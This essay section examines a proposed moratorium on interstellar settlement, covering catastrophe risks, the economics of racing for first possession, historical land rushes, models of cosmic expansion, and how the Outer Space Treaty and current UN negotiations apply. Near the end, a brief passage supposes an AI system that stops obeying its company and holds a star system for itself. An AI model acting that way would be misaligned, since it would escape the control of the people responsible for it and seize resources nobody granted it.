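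A disaster that struck while everyone still lived around one star would be a far larger loss than the galaxies lost by waiting. Suppose that each year brings a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would end civilisation here but spare a settlement around another star. A century's ban would then carry about a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, an expected loss roughly 500,000 times as large as the loss of those galaxies.

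Few disasters fit that description, because the ban would leave the rest of the Solar System open. In the EA Forum essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) sorts catastrophes by how far they reach. Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear war threaten one planet, so self-sufficient settlements elsewhere in the Solar System would survive them. Extrasolar settlements protect against disasters that could destroy a civilisation confined to one star system, such as extreme solar flares, nearby exploding stars and failures of giant structures around the Sun. Life on Earth has survived solar flares and exploding stars for billions of years, so the yearly chance of a natural disaster on this scale is probably far below one in 10,000. The overall risk could rise as people build larger machines around the Sun. A hostile superintelligence could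 also destroy a civilisation confined to one star system, but it could send probes after settlers elsewhere.

This suggests keeping self-sufficient settlements within the Solar System legal during the moratorium. A treaty that also froze these settlements would, while in force, lose most of the protection that space offers.

### Time for reflection

The long reflection is the best-known proposal for using the time. Humanity would first bring existential risk down to a low level, then work out what is valuable, and only then use the resources of the universe. Among its proponents, Ord has suggested that the second stage last centuries or more, and MacAskill perhaps a million years. On Ord's figures, the loss from waiting even a million years would be only one part in 5,000.

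New facts could change a civilisation's aims as well as its plans. Ord gives the example of a civilisation that sets out to bring life to a universe it believes is barren. If it found other worlds full of simple life, it might turn to exploration and stewardship instead. Self-copying probes already sent out to spread life could make that impossible.

The economist Robin Hanson, lead author of the grabby aliens model, rejects the idea of a long reflection outright in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). The forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his reasons. He argues that small choices by many people add up, within a few decades, to changes that are too hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static society devoted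 to discussing values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, and it might last forever.

In the discussion below the post, one reader agreed that the long reflection sounded dystopian but thought the alternatives were worse, since they included extinction and uncontrolled changes in human values. The same reader doubted that people would find stasis so strange, because most of human history changed very slowly. Others attributed the dispute to different values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future society of human minds copied into software, called brain emulations, and these readers thought it would contain little that people now care about. Hanson replied that it would contain much that he values. He prefers an unregulated world like that to an eternal reflection, and he has little confidence that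 the rules people adopted after a long reflection would improve it.

Hanson's objection is much weaker against an extrasolar moratorium than against the full proposal. He accepts that a society could perhaps hold back change in one or two fields for a while to think over a major decision. A ban on settling probes restricts one activity that nobody yet practises, and leaves culture, technology and politics on Earth free to change. His point about vetoes still applies, because a rule that only a broad consensus could lift has the weakness he describes.

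But if society keeps changing, the people who finally decide may be no wiser than we are, and their values could have drifted for reasons unrelated to argument or evidence. Another reader pointed out that the decisions about advanced AI will probably come within a century or two, long before a reflection lasting many centuries would reach any conclusions. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* makes a related point about option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Deferring the decision on space settlement creates such value if later decision-makers have more insight. It creates little in the dangerous futures, those run by indifferent or malicious agents, because those agents would choose worse than we would.

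A moratorium needs some protection for the people who will later decide what to do with space. If one government gained control of the world during the ban, the delay would only have kept space unclaimed for that government.

### Dangers that multiply with settlements

JordanStone gives a different reason to wait, which is that some disasters could start in one star system and spread to all the others. This argument does not depend on anyone becoming wiser about ethics. One possible disaster is vacuum decay. Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it is not, an experiment at high enough energy might create a bubble of the more stable state, which would grow at the speed of light and destroy all the matter it reached. Another is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Someone could also release self-copying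 machines built to kill.

Let p be the chance that one settlement starts such a disaster in a given century. If the settlements act independently, the chance that at least one of N settlements does so within T centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × T).

If p is one in a billion, a single settlement has a one in a million chance of starting the disaster over 100,000 years, and a million settlements together have a 63 per cent chance. JordanStone concludes that a galaxy full of independent settlements will almost certainly destroy itself eventually, and that governments should ban interstellar travel until someone has solved these dangers and worked out how to govern a galaxy.

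Spreading out protects a civilisation from disasters that stay where they start, which is the obvious objection to waiting. Ord compares scattered settlements to a species, which is much harder to wipe out than any one of its members. If ten settlements each have a 10 per cent chance of failing for separate local reasons, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. A million more settlements would add almost nothing to that protection, and each would be another place where a disaster that spreads could begin. Together, these considerations favour a small number of settlements over either one or a million.

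The weight of the multiplication argument depends on whether such disasters are possible. JordanStone guesses that there is a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay could happen and a 20 per cent chance that a strange matter disaster could. He considers hostile self-copying machines certainly possible and gives them a 75 per cent chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation. These are one person's estimates, with little measurement behind them. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that most of the listed disasters either allow a defence or rest on shaky physics. Another reader argued that backups kept in many places would make local damage temporary. JordanStone answered that he knew of no defence against vacuum decay. Defence against self-copying machines is more plausible, especially if Wiblin is right that holding a galaxy takes fewer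 resources than conquering it.

Settlers also could not be sure of outrunning a disaster that travels at the speed of light. Speeds close to that of light do not simply add, so two probes that leave home in opposite directions at 70 per cent of light speed move apart at 94 per cent of it, and a signal from one can still catch the other. One commenter made this point in reply to another, who had suggested that probes leaving at nearly light speed would separate at almost twice that speed and so escape each other's disasters. The expansion of space will eventually cut galaxies off from one another, but this takes billions of years. Ord estimates that it will take about 150 billion years for the galaxies nearest to our own group.

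The formula also assumes that p never falls and that settlements act independently. If every probe carried the same reliable overseer, as Forethought proposes, p might be so small that even billions of settlements posed little danger. JordanStone proposes a similar but more demanding solution, a governing system that would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, resist every attempt to overthrow or evade it, know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster, watch for all of them and have the power to intervene. He admits that this comes close to describing God and sounds authoritarian, and he thinks it might take a superintelligence. A moratorium tied to this standard might never end, and it would be hard to tell when anyone had met the standard.

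A more modest option is to wait for a better understanding of physics. JordanStone expects that advances in particle physics will eventually show whether vacuum decay is possible. If it is impossible, the most serious danger he describes disappears, and settlement can go ahead with less supervision. If it is possible, founders would need to know how much energy it takes to trigger before they gave distant settlers control of whole stars. By Ord's figures, taking 10,000 years to find out would shrink the reachable universe by one part in 500,000.

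## What an open race would waste

Economists who study first possession predict that groups competing for space will rush, even though they would lose very little by waiting. When ownership goes to whoever arrives first, people arrive too early and spend much of the prize's value on winning it. The theory works fairly well for frontier land. It applies only partly to other stars, because nobody could spend more than a tiny fraction of a prize that large.

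First possession is attractive partly because it picks out a single owner without an auction or committee. *Original Assignment of Private Property*, an encyclopedia survey, adds that people often see the rule as egalitarian, because everyone has an equal chance at the start whatever their class, race or religion. But contestants in a race to the stars would not start with equal chances, because those who controlled more of the Sun's energy could send faster probes.

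### Why racers come too early

The standard account goes back to a 1968 paper by the economist Yoram Barzel on the timing of innovations. *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (Haddock 1986) applied it to land. Suppose farmers in the East earn 200 a year. An empty plot in the West would earn less now, but the amount rises by 10 every year. The best time to move is the year it reaches 200. But a farmer who waits until then will find the plot taken, because a rival will have moved a year earlier, giving up 10 to own it for good. Another rival would move a year before that, giving up 20 and then 10, and so on. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, somebody takes the plot ten years too soon, when it yields only 100. The early losses then cancel the later gains, so opening up the West makes nobody richer.

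The same thing happens with any asset whose yield grows steadily. Suppose a site would bring in a rent, meaning yearly income after running costs, of R(t) = R₀e^(gt) in year t. Claiming the site costs C, paid once, and the discount rate r is higher than the growth rate g. The value today of claiming it in year T is

V(T) = R₀e^(−(r − g)T) / (r − g) − Ce^(−rT).

An owner with a secure title can choose the year that makes V largest. Putting off the claim for a year saves the interest on C and gives up that year's rent, so the owner waits until the two are equal:

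R(T) = rC.

Racers cannot wait that long. As long as claiming would bring any profit at all, someone will do it a little sooner to keep the others out. The site therefore goes at the first date when claiming it breaks even, V(T) = 0, which means

R(T) = (r − g)C.

The table shows the difference when R₀ = 1, C = 100, r = 5 per cent and g = 3 per cent.

| | Rent on entry | Year of entry | Value today |
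|---|---|---|---|
| Secure owner | 5 | 54 | about 10 |
| Racers | 2 | 23 | 0 |

The winner of the race spends 100 to claim a site worth 100 at the time, and so ends up no richer than the losers.

The waste comes from growth. If g were zero, both conditions would be R = rC, and racers would enter at the right time. Falling costs make the problem worse, which matters for space because launch technology keeps getting cheaper. If the cost of claiming also fell by 10 per cent a year, a secure owner would wait until year 21 and gain about 29 in today's value, while racers would enter in year 5 and again gain nothing.

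If something prevents early entry, rivals compete in other ways. Haddock argues that when the supply of an asset is fixed, extra effort cannot produce more of it, so people put that effort into reaching it first. They add effort until the last unit earns no more than it would elsewhere.

What an open race wastes depends on what possession gives the owner. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, distinguishes possessing a whole stock from possessing only what someone takes out of it. Groups will race to land probes if landing one gives them a whole star system, but they will race to dig if they own only the material they have dug up. Haddock describes the second kind of race in oil fields with many owners, who drill too many wells and pump too fast because oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. A space rule that let people use resources but not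 claim places could have the same effect on settlers.

### When a race wastes less

Racing uses up the whole prize only if the racers are evenly matched. Suppose one group can claim the site in the table for 80, while everyone else would pay 100. The others would break even in year 23, when the site is worth 100, so the group only has to enter just before then. Its profit of 20 is worth about 6 today, compared with 12 under a secure title. If the group's cost were 40 or less, it would want to enter by year 23 anyway, and competition would not reduce its profit.

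A visible lead also reduces waste. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* models firms whose chance of making a discovery depends on their accumulated experience. When firms can see each other's progress and a follower can't catch up, even a slight lead makes it pointless for the follower to compete. If news of a rival's progress arrives late, the follower stays in the race because it can leap ahead before the leader reacts. Openness about launch preparations might save resources, but it would do so by making weaker groups give up, which is a poor result for anyone who wants a ban so that several powers stay in contention.

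Haddock prefers rules that take away the reward for coming early. A government can take title to empty land and auction it once it becomes useful, tax away the growth in its value, or let titles expire. In the example above, a title lasting about 25 and a half years would delay the racers until year 54, because only then would the rent collected before the title expired repay the cost. But each rule needs an authority that can enforce it. Haddock concedes that if governments can enrich themselves by taking title, they will compete to take it, and the strongest will win. Expiry would be especially hard to enforce in space, because somebody would have to take a settled star system back from its occupants.

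The best argument for first possession is that it rewards discovery. Nobody can auction an invention no one has imagined yet, so patents go to whoever invents something first, though only for a limited time. Haddock thinks this argument rarely applies to land. He expects first possession to be particularly wasteful for things that people can identify before they are worth taking, such as the surface of the Moon. The nearest stars also fit this description, since astronomers can map them from Earth.

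*Right on Time* (Oliar and Stern, 2019) describes a trade-off over when to award ownership, found in the law of land, patents, copyright and trademarks. Awarding it early may give exclusive rights to someone who cannot put the resource to its best use, but awarding it late prolongs the contest. A moratorium delays the award, so unless it also changes who will own what, it gives rivals more time to prepare for the day it ends.

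### Homesteads and land runs

The United States used first possession to give away public land. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could get land without buying it if they lived on it for five years, improved it and built a home. Haddock had written that the government gave away little land by first possession, but Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, put the total at 270 million acres, more than one and a half times the area of Texas. Some economists, including Anderson and Hill (1990) in *The Race for Property Rights*, argued that the rush to make claims wasted much of the land's value.

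Homesteading also seems to have done lasting damage. In *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence*, Allen and Leonard (2021) used land records and modern satellite data to compare homesteaded land with land that the government sold for cash between 1862 and 1940. They found that homesteading still has a negative effect on land use, and that neither land quality nor differences between the settlers can explain it. This is only indirect evidence about racing, because cash buyers also had to reach the land office first. They paid $1.25 an acre and owned the land at once, whereas homesteaders had to occupy and farm their plots. The damage may therefore come from the requirement to settle the land rather than from the race to claim it.

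The Oklahoma land run of 22 April 1889 was closer to a pure race. At noon a gunshot opened part of Indian Territory to settlers, who rushed in on horses and in wagons to claim plots. In effect, the government had banned settlement until a fixed date and then allowed first possession. This stopped most people from farming too early, but they could still compete on speed. Some, who became known as sooners, sneaked in the night before and hid in the grass so they could claim land the next day. They gained from breaking the ban if the land office accepted their claims.

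The Oklahoma runs probably wasted less than their reputation suggests. Land and census records suggest there were far fewer racers than newspapers and eyewitnesses reported. At a later opening of 3.5 million acres, settlers left about four-fifths of the land unclaimed that day. People raced for the best plots and ignored those that were not worth the trouble, as the model would predict. *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) treats the runs as competition by time instead of price. The government also gave away some Oklahoma land by lottery, where speed did not improve anyone's chances. *The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) compares the lottery with the rushes.

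Homesteading may also have had a purpose that the waste argument leaves out. Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, argued that early settlement served to secure the land. The Confederacy, foreign powers and Native tribes all threatened the government's hold on the West, and settlers established American control in practice. On this view, the money lost by opening a farm years too early was part of the cost of defending the territory.

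The later history supports this argument. In their sample of 16 western states, Allen and Leonard found that 63 per cent of homesteads came after 1895, when nobody was likely to take the West by force. They argue that the threat by then was legal, because the government had taken large areas of Native land under dubious or broken treaties and courts might have ordered it to give the land back. Returning land was much harder once settlers had moved in. In 1984 the Supreme Court acknowledged that an influx of settlers might have shrunk a reservation in fact, even if no law had reduced it.

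Allen's argument explains why a government might encourage a rush, but it does not show that the rush made people as a whole better off. The tribes lost much of what the United States secured. Barzel's model leaves out that loss because it assumes the land had no owner. A government could use the same strategy in space by rushing a probe to a nearby star it has no use for, so that the place is already settled before any court rules on it or any treaty covers it.

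Lenient treatment of early arrivals makes this strategy more attractive. During the first decades of homesteading, American officials let squatters become homesteaders without penalty. Haddock argues that the law should generally uphold a clear title even if someone acquired it wastefully, because the wasted resources are already gone and owners need security to invest. That is sensible once the race is over, but a group that expects leniency has less reason to respect a ban. A moratorium should therefore settle in advance whether an illegal launch can ever lead to ownership.

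### How much of space a race would burn

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies the logic of first possession to space colonization. In his model, probes called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, build colonies there and send out more seeds. Each empty oasis goes to whoever lands first. Colonies have different goals and are free to pursue them. After enough generations, the colonies at the frontier will be those whose ancestors advanced fastest, whatever most colonists want.

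Suppose each colony launches N seeds, and it takes A seeds for one to survive the journey. If N is larger than A, the number of colonies grows. Some colonies could then give up part of that growth to move faster, for instance by launching sooner or making faster seeds, and they would become the new frontier. Colonies at the frontier would keep trading growth for speed until N = A, when each founds just one successor on average. All the growth at each star then goes into replacing the seeds lost on the way to the next.

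If the danger per light-year is constant, doubling a seed's ability to penetrate it reduces A to its square root. A million of these hardier seeds are then worth as much as a trillion plain ones, so colonists would spend up to a million times as much on each.

Even so, Hanson expects the settlers to leave some resources unused. He compares them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. They would use whatever allowed fast growth and then move on, because projects such as capturing most of a star's light might take too long to pay off. Much of the loss would be projects that nobody stayed to build. Hanson also finds that colonists following this strategy would not leave the Solar System in earnest until growth there had begun to slow. That makes premature launches somewhat less worrying, though growth might peak within decades in an industrial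 explosion.

Sandberg later reached a much less alarming conclusion, that even very fast expansion uses only a tiny share of the resources it gains. On his assumptions, the mass of one solar system, turned into probes and the energy to drive them, could send 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of 10²² stars at 96 per cent of light speed. (He prints a tenth of this mass, which does not match his formula.) Going faster would save little time, since light itself would take only about 4 per cent less. The distance from which settlers have to gather resources also grows slowly, with the cube root of γ, the factor that measures how close a probe is to light speed. Raising γ from 2 to 100 million would make that distance only 464 times as great, and heat from interstellar gas would destroy a probe long before it went that fast.

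He allows two exceptions. The first is an unreliable route. The number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with distance, so a route is usually either safe enough for a few probes or so dangerous that the sender should make vast numbers of tiny ones. The second is a race in which both sides have reached the highest possible speed but can still send more probes, like buying extra lottery tickets.

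An open race could waste much of the value of the prize. Suppose two equal groups spend x and y on probes for a prize worth P, and the first group's chance of winning is x/(x + y). Each does best by spending P/4 when the other does the same, so together they spend half the value of the prize. With n equal groups, the total is (n − 1)/n of that value, or 90 per cent if there are ten.

But groups starting from the Solar System could use up at most its resources, while competing for the 10²² stars in Sandberg's count. The prediction that racers use up the whole prize therefore cannot hold for the first wave of launches. The race could still be a disaster for people at home if rival powers poured the Solar System's energy and material into probes. Nearly all of the prize is at risk only if settlers go on to use up each star they capture to reach the next, as they do in Hanson's model.

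The main difference between the two papers is therefore the number of stops. Hanson's settlers cross space in many hops, so selection acts over many generations, while Armstrong and Sandberg's probes may need only two hops. If probes can survive a direct flight to another galaxy, they will also outrun a wave that has to stop and build along the way. Hanson shows that seeds always fly faster than the wave advances. The number of stops depends on how many probes survive a long journey, and the unreliable routes that Sandberg treats as an exception are normal for Hanson.

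Dust is thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, so Hanson's model probably fits the nearer stars better and Sandberg's fits the distant galaxies, which hold almost all the resources. A race is therefore unlikely to burn most of the reachable universe for speed. Forethought is more cautious and calls the extent of the waste unclear, because nobody knows how quickly a settler could harvest most of a star's energy. It proposes that the overseer on each probe enforce rules against racing. It also worries that racing would favour settlers who care only about acquiring more. That worry is weaker if matching the fastest settlers takes a small part of a star's resources, because those who want to live well could then keep up and still have most of the resources left.

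Both models assume that nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems. Sandberg's also assumes that a claim is secure once someone has made it. If rivals could still take it away, settlers would have to keep devoting resources to defence after they landed, or use up their resources before someone else did. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10³⁰. That figure relies on the disputed idea that a civilisation could compute far more by waiting for the universe to cool. If the figure is even roughly right, using up a galaxy for fear of losing it would waste far more than burning a few stars to travel faster.

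Sandberg's result about speed is reassuring, but he warns that bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste, because nobody can enforce coordination once settlers are far apart. Hanson (2008) similarly argues that whether our descendants plunder their surroundings or use them sparingly depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A moratorium would give governments time to agree on rules before anyone is too far away to be held to them. If it ended without any, groups would race for territory as settlers did in the Oklahoma land rush, and some would already have started.

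## What present space law already forbids

The United Nations' *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), which binds more than 110 countries including the United States, Russia and China, bars countries from claiming any part of space, including stars. But it lets countries and their companies send craft wherever they like, and governments disagree about how much an owner may keep of what its craft collects. A country or company that sends a probe to settle space could exploit that disagreement.

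Suppose a country that has joined the treaty licenses a company to send a probe to settle Alpha Centauri. The probe lands on an asteroid, builds factories from it and makes copies of itself. The company never claims the asteroid, the planets or the star, but it keeps everything its machines produce.

### How the treaty applies to the launch

Article I helps the company. It makes outer space free for all states to explore and use on an equal footing, with "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". This freedom extends beyond the Solar System, although the later Moon Agreement applies only within it. NASA has sent five craft on courses out of the Solar System without legal objections from other governments. Article I also requires the use of space to benefit all countries, which a critic of the launch could cite. But when the US Senate considered the treaty in 1967, its Foreign Relations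 Committee recorded that the United States would remain free to decide how it shared the benefits.

Article II stops the licensing government from annexing any part of space. It bars "national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The American lawyer Stephen Gorove argued in 1969 that the word "national" leaves private people free to own parts of space. Most space lawyers reject this, because a title to land is worth little unless a government recognises and enforces it, and a government that did so would be exercising the sovereignty that the article forbids. Gregory Nemitz, an American who had listed a claim to the asteroid Eros in a private registry, sent NASA a $20 parking bill after it landed a craft there in 2001. The State Department told him that Article II ruled out private ownership of an asteroid, and a federal court dismissed his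 lawsuit in 2004.

Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A government must authorise a company's activity and supervise it for as long as it continues. Supervision would be close to impossible at Alpha Centauri, because the government would learn of a violation more than four years late and its order to stop would take just as long to arrive. One could argue that a government may not license a mission it cannot supervise, and that the treaty therefore already forbids sending probes to settle other star systems, but this argument is untested. NASA lost contact with Pioneer 10 and Pioneer 11, two of its five craft leaving the solar system, without causing a legal dispute, but neither craft could build anything. A government that wanted to refuse a licence could use the argument, but it could not count on other governments to accept it.

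Under Article VII, a country that launches an object, orders its launch or provides the launch site is liable for damage the object does to other countries or their citizens. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. But a probe that takes over an empty asteroid damages nothing that anyone owns, so nobody could claim compensation for losing the chance to go there. Liability for the probe's descendants is also uncertain. They would leave from Alpha Centauri, which is no country's territory, and the company's government could say it had neither launched them nor ordered the launch.

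Under Article VIII, landing on another world does not change who owns a spacecraft, so the company still owns the probe and the parts it carried. It is less clear whether the company would own a factory made from local metal, because the article covers objects launched into space and the metal was already there.

Article IX requires countries to act with due regard for one another's interests. A government must consult others before allowing an activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with theirs. But it does not need their consent, so the launch could go ahead after the talks even if every other government opposed it. The company's government could also deny that it had to consult anyone, because no other country has activities at Alpha Centauri to interfere with.

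Finally, Article XVI lets a country leave the treaty a year after giving notice. At 80 per cent of light speed, the probe would take more than five years to arrive. Its government could therefore license the launch lawfully, give notice the same day and be out of the treaty for over four years before the landing. Many lawyers think the ban on national appropriation has become customary law, which binds countries whether or not they belong to the treaty. If they are right, leaving would not make a later claim lawful, but it would still end the duties to supervise and consult, except where those have also become customary law.

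| Act | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|
| The government declares Alpha Centauri its territory | Barred |
| The government recognises the company's title to a planet or asteroid | Barred, in the view of most lawyers |
| The company launches without authorisation | A breach by its government |
| The company launches with a licence | Allowed, if its government can meet its duty to supervise |
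| The company keeps the probe it sent | Allowed |
| The company owns the metal its machines extract | Disputed |
| The company shuts later arrivals out | Contrary to free access, but governments disagree about safety zones |
| The company's machines use up the whole system | Disputed, with no agreed limit |

### Who owns what a machine digs up

In 2015 the United States became the first country to give its citizens the right to own, use and sell resources they extract commercially in space, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law that allows space resources to be owned and requires companies to get a permit. The United Arab Emirates provided for resource permits in its 2019 space law. Under Japan's 2021 law, a company owns the resources it extracts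 under a government-approved plan.

Supporters of these laws compare space to the high seas, where no country owns the ocean but a crew owns the fish it catches. Past practice supports their view. The United States and the Soviet Union both treated the Moon rock they brought home as their own, and a New York auction house sold Soviet samples in 1993. But the amounts were tiny and the purpose was scientific, as with the asteroid material that Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx collected.

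Opponents reply that Article II forbids appropriation by "use" and makes no exception for material dug up in space. Mined asteroids, unlike fish, also do not replenish themselves. A disputed line in the *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by Freeland and Ahmed (2025), which is under negotiation at the United Nations, supports the opponents' view by calling space resources "an integral part of outer space". If they are, the ban on appropriating outer space covers them too. When President Trump issued an order in 2020 encouraging Americans to mine the Moon and asteroids, the Russian space agency Roscosmos likened the policy to seizing territory.

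Critics also object that a few countries are settling the question by acting on their own reading. Under treaty law, later practice counts towards a treaty's meaning if it shows that the parties agree on that meaning. NASA had this in mind in 2020 when it contracted to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, for a dollar in one case. Objections such as Russia's make it harder to argue that the parties agree, so countries that dislike the permissive reading have a reason to keep objecting, even while the quantities are trivial.

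The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, adopt the permissive reading. Dozens of countries have signed since, but not China or Russia. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" leaves room to argue that extraction on a large enough scale would be appropriation. A possible addition to the United Nations draft uses almost the same words. According to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), the negotiators had not reached a common understanding on it by October 2025.

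Under the permissive reading, the company at Alpha Centauri could own an entire industry built from asteroid metal without owning the ground beneath it, while under the strict reading even its first factory would be unlawful. If a moratorium stops the probe from leaving, the governments that sign it can put off choosing between the readings, but they will have to choose before they lift it.

### Safety zones and keep-out zones

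The Artemis Accords also provide for safety zones. An operator announces where it is working and what could go wrong, and others coordinate with it before they enter the area. The zone's size should reflect the operation, and the zone should end when the operation does. The signatories also commit to respecting free access. Critics fear that the zones will work like territory anyway, because whoever first sets up equipment at a scarce site, such as an icy crater near the Moon's south pole, can ask everyone else to stay clear.

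American officials have expressed the same fear about their rivals. In a directive of July 2025, NASA's acting administrator Sean Duffy warned that the first country to put a nuclear reactor on the Moon "could potentially declare a keep-out zone", which he thought could seriously hamper the planned American presence. China and Russia had announced plans for a joint reactor by the mid-2030s. To get there first, Duffy ordered NASA to have a reactor ready to launch by around the end of the decade.

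In *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026), the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) lists papers for the committee's June 2026 session. They include the Lunar Policy Platform's draft policy report on lunar reactors and the Outer Space Institute's paper on notices to lunar missions. The co-chairs of the committee's team on lunar activities also submitted considerations for a possible international mechanism. The draft principles on space resources would require operators to preserve free access to all areas of the Moon and other celestial bodies, but they set no maximum size for a zone.

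The idea of a temporary safety zone would be hard to apply to a settling probe. If a zone's size depends on the operation, a zone around self-copying factories would grow as the factories spread, and it would have no natural end because the factories need never stop. A company could keep every later arrival out of Alpha Centauri by declaring one safety zone after another, each justified by actual machinery there.

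### What the United Nations could agree by 2027

The natural place to negotiate an extrasolar clause is the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, the UN body where governments drafted the 1967 treaty. Its working group on space resources has a mandate to prepare recommended principles. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group should finish them in 2027, after which the General Assembly might adopt them as a resolution.

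Several of the draft principles would apply to the company's launch. In the version that Freeland and Ahmed circulated in July 2025, a government would have to review a private mission fully before authorising it. It would also have to give due regard to countries that cannot yet take part in space resource activities but may wish to later. That goes further than Article IX's duty to consult, which concerns interference with other countries' activities, because these countries have no activities yet. Operators would have to restore the places they worked as far as practicable, which would be very hard for a probe that turns asteroids into factories. One country proposed considering a special international body to ensure compliance.

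Other parts of the draft would help the company. A bracketed phrase, which governments have not agreed on, would exclude solar energy from the definition of space resources. The principles would then not cover capturing a star's light, even though starlight is the main thing a settling probe would use. Another bracketed word would limit the principles to missions whose "primary" purpose is to find, extract or use resources, and the company could say that its primary purpose was settlement. The principles would probably not be binding in any case.

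By 2026 the group was negotiating line by line. Its chair, Steven Freeland, reported that April that members were working through the preamble, the definitions and the principles in order, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. He and his vice-chair were to send governments a consolidated draft by early September. The group planned up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, before the next annual session, and aimed for consensus by 2027. Late 2026 therefore falls in the middle of the last planned round of talks.

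The parent committee is in worse shape. Its June 2026 session ended without an adopted report, and therefore without an agreed agenda or schedule for 2027 (Martinez, *COPUOS at a turning point*, 2026). Italy, which chairs the committee, was to seek agreement on both at the General Assembly in October. The committee decides everything by consensus, so any one of its 110 members can block a text. In February the United States had rejected the term "developing countries", and in June China and others refused to drop it. The United Nations' transcript of the *69th session, 858th meeting* (2026) shows that delegates spent part of the last afternoon debating whether a paragraph recorded a decision or merely a view.

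A larger conference, UNISPACE IV, might take up the matter, following those held in 1968, 1982 and 1999. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV Non Paper* recommends holding it in 2027 because the committee's work on space resources, lunar activities and sustainability comes together that year. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document*, from May 2025, proposes a special session of up to ten days, open to every UN member, with 12 to 23 July as possible dates. Its draft list of topics includes lunar coordination and space resources and leaves a blank for others, so a government could in principle propose adding extrasolar missions.

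But countries have not yet agreed to hold the conference. By June 2026 Italy's proposal had 30 co-sponsors, not including the United States, China or Russia. Russia supported the chair's plan for further talks, and China said it favoured the conference. The committee still could not reach consensus and left the decision to a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Italy would then take the result to the General Assembly. Martinez adds that even with a large contribution from Austria, the proposed host, the conference would be short of money.

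An extrasolar clause could therefore reach the agenda, but UNISPACE IV is a poor basis for a plan because the conference may not take place and its declaration would not bind anyone. Italy also has other priorities. In its *National statement at Side-event UNOOSA* (2026), the Permanent Mission of Italy to the UN stressed training for developing countries, sustainable use of orbits and wider membership of the committee. MacAskill expects an extrasolar clause to meet little resistance, and he may be right about its substance. But the committee works by consensus, so governments can hold up a clause they don't mind in order to get something else.

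A non-binding extrasolar clause could still be useful, because governments could later make it binding. In 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for space that included the ban on national appropriation, and four years later governments put the same ban into the treaty. An extrasolar clause could start in the resource principles if UNISPACE IV fails. Governments could also amend the treaty directly, which doesn't require consensus. Any party may propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it. But it binds only the countries that accept it, so the country most likely to launch could stay out.

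### What the treaty leaves open

The treaty has no inspectors and no penalties, and no court can hear a dispute unless the governments involved accept its authority. In practice, governments enforce Article II by protesting. Colombia's constitution counts a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, as part of the country. When Colombia joined the treaty, it declared its understanding that nothing in the treaty contradicted the rights it claims. The Dutch Treaty Database records Germany's reply that the declaration had no effect on Colombia's obligations under Article II. Such protests keep a claim from gaining acceptance, and they work reasonably well when the claim exists only on paper, but they would not remove a factory that the claimant had already built.

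The treaty does not require countries outside it to license or supervise anyone. Iran, which launches its own satellites, has signed but not ratified it. A company could also move to a country that has never joined. Its former government might still be responsible for it if the owners kept their nationality, but the treaty assigns responsibility to the "appropriate" state without defining the term. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with light rules, and a space company that needed only one successful launch could rely on a single willing government.

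The treaty's drafters had only governments and organisations of people in mind, so it fits AI systems badly. While an AI system works for a company, lawyers can treat it as equipment and hold the company's government responsible. This becomes harder if the system stops obeying the company, or if nobody ever controlled it. The country it launched from would probably still be liable for damage. But Article II forbids *national* appropriation, and a machine that holds a star system for itself does not do so on behalf of any nation. Gorove's argument about private owners fails mainly because those owners need a government to uphold their title, but a machine able to defend the star system on its own would not need one.

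The most difficult gap concerns use on a scale that amounts to ownership. Article I permits use and Article II forbids appropriation by means of use, but the treaty has no test for telling them apart. Suppose the company's first factory consumes an asteroid one kilometre across, with a mass of about a trillion kilograms, and total consumption then doubles repeatedly. After about 31 doublings, which would take three decades at one doubling a year, the machines will have used as much material as the entire asteroid belt contains. A lawyer who accepts the permissive reading would have trouble saying which doubling turned lawful extraction into appropriation.

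## What colonial claims rules did to the race for territory

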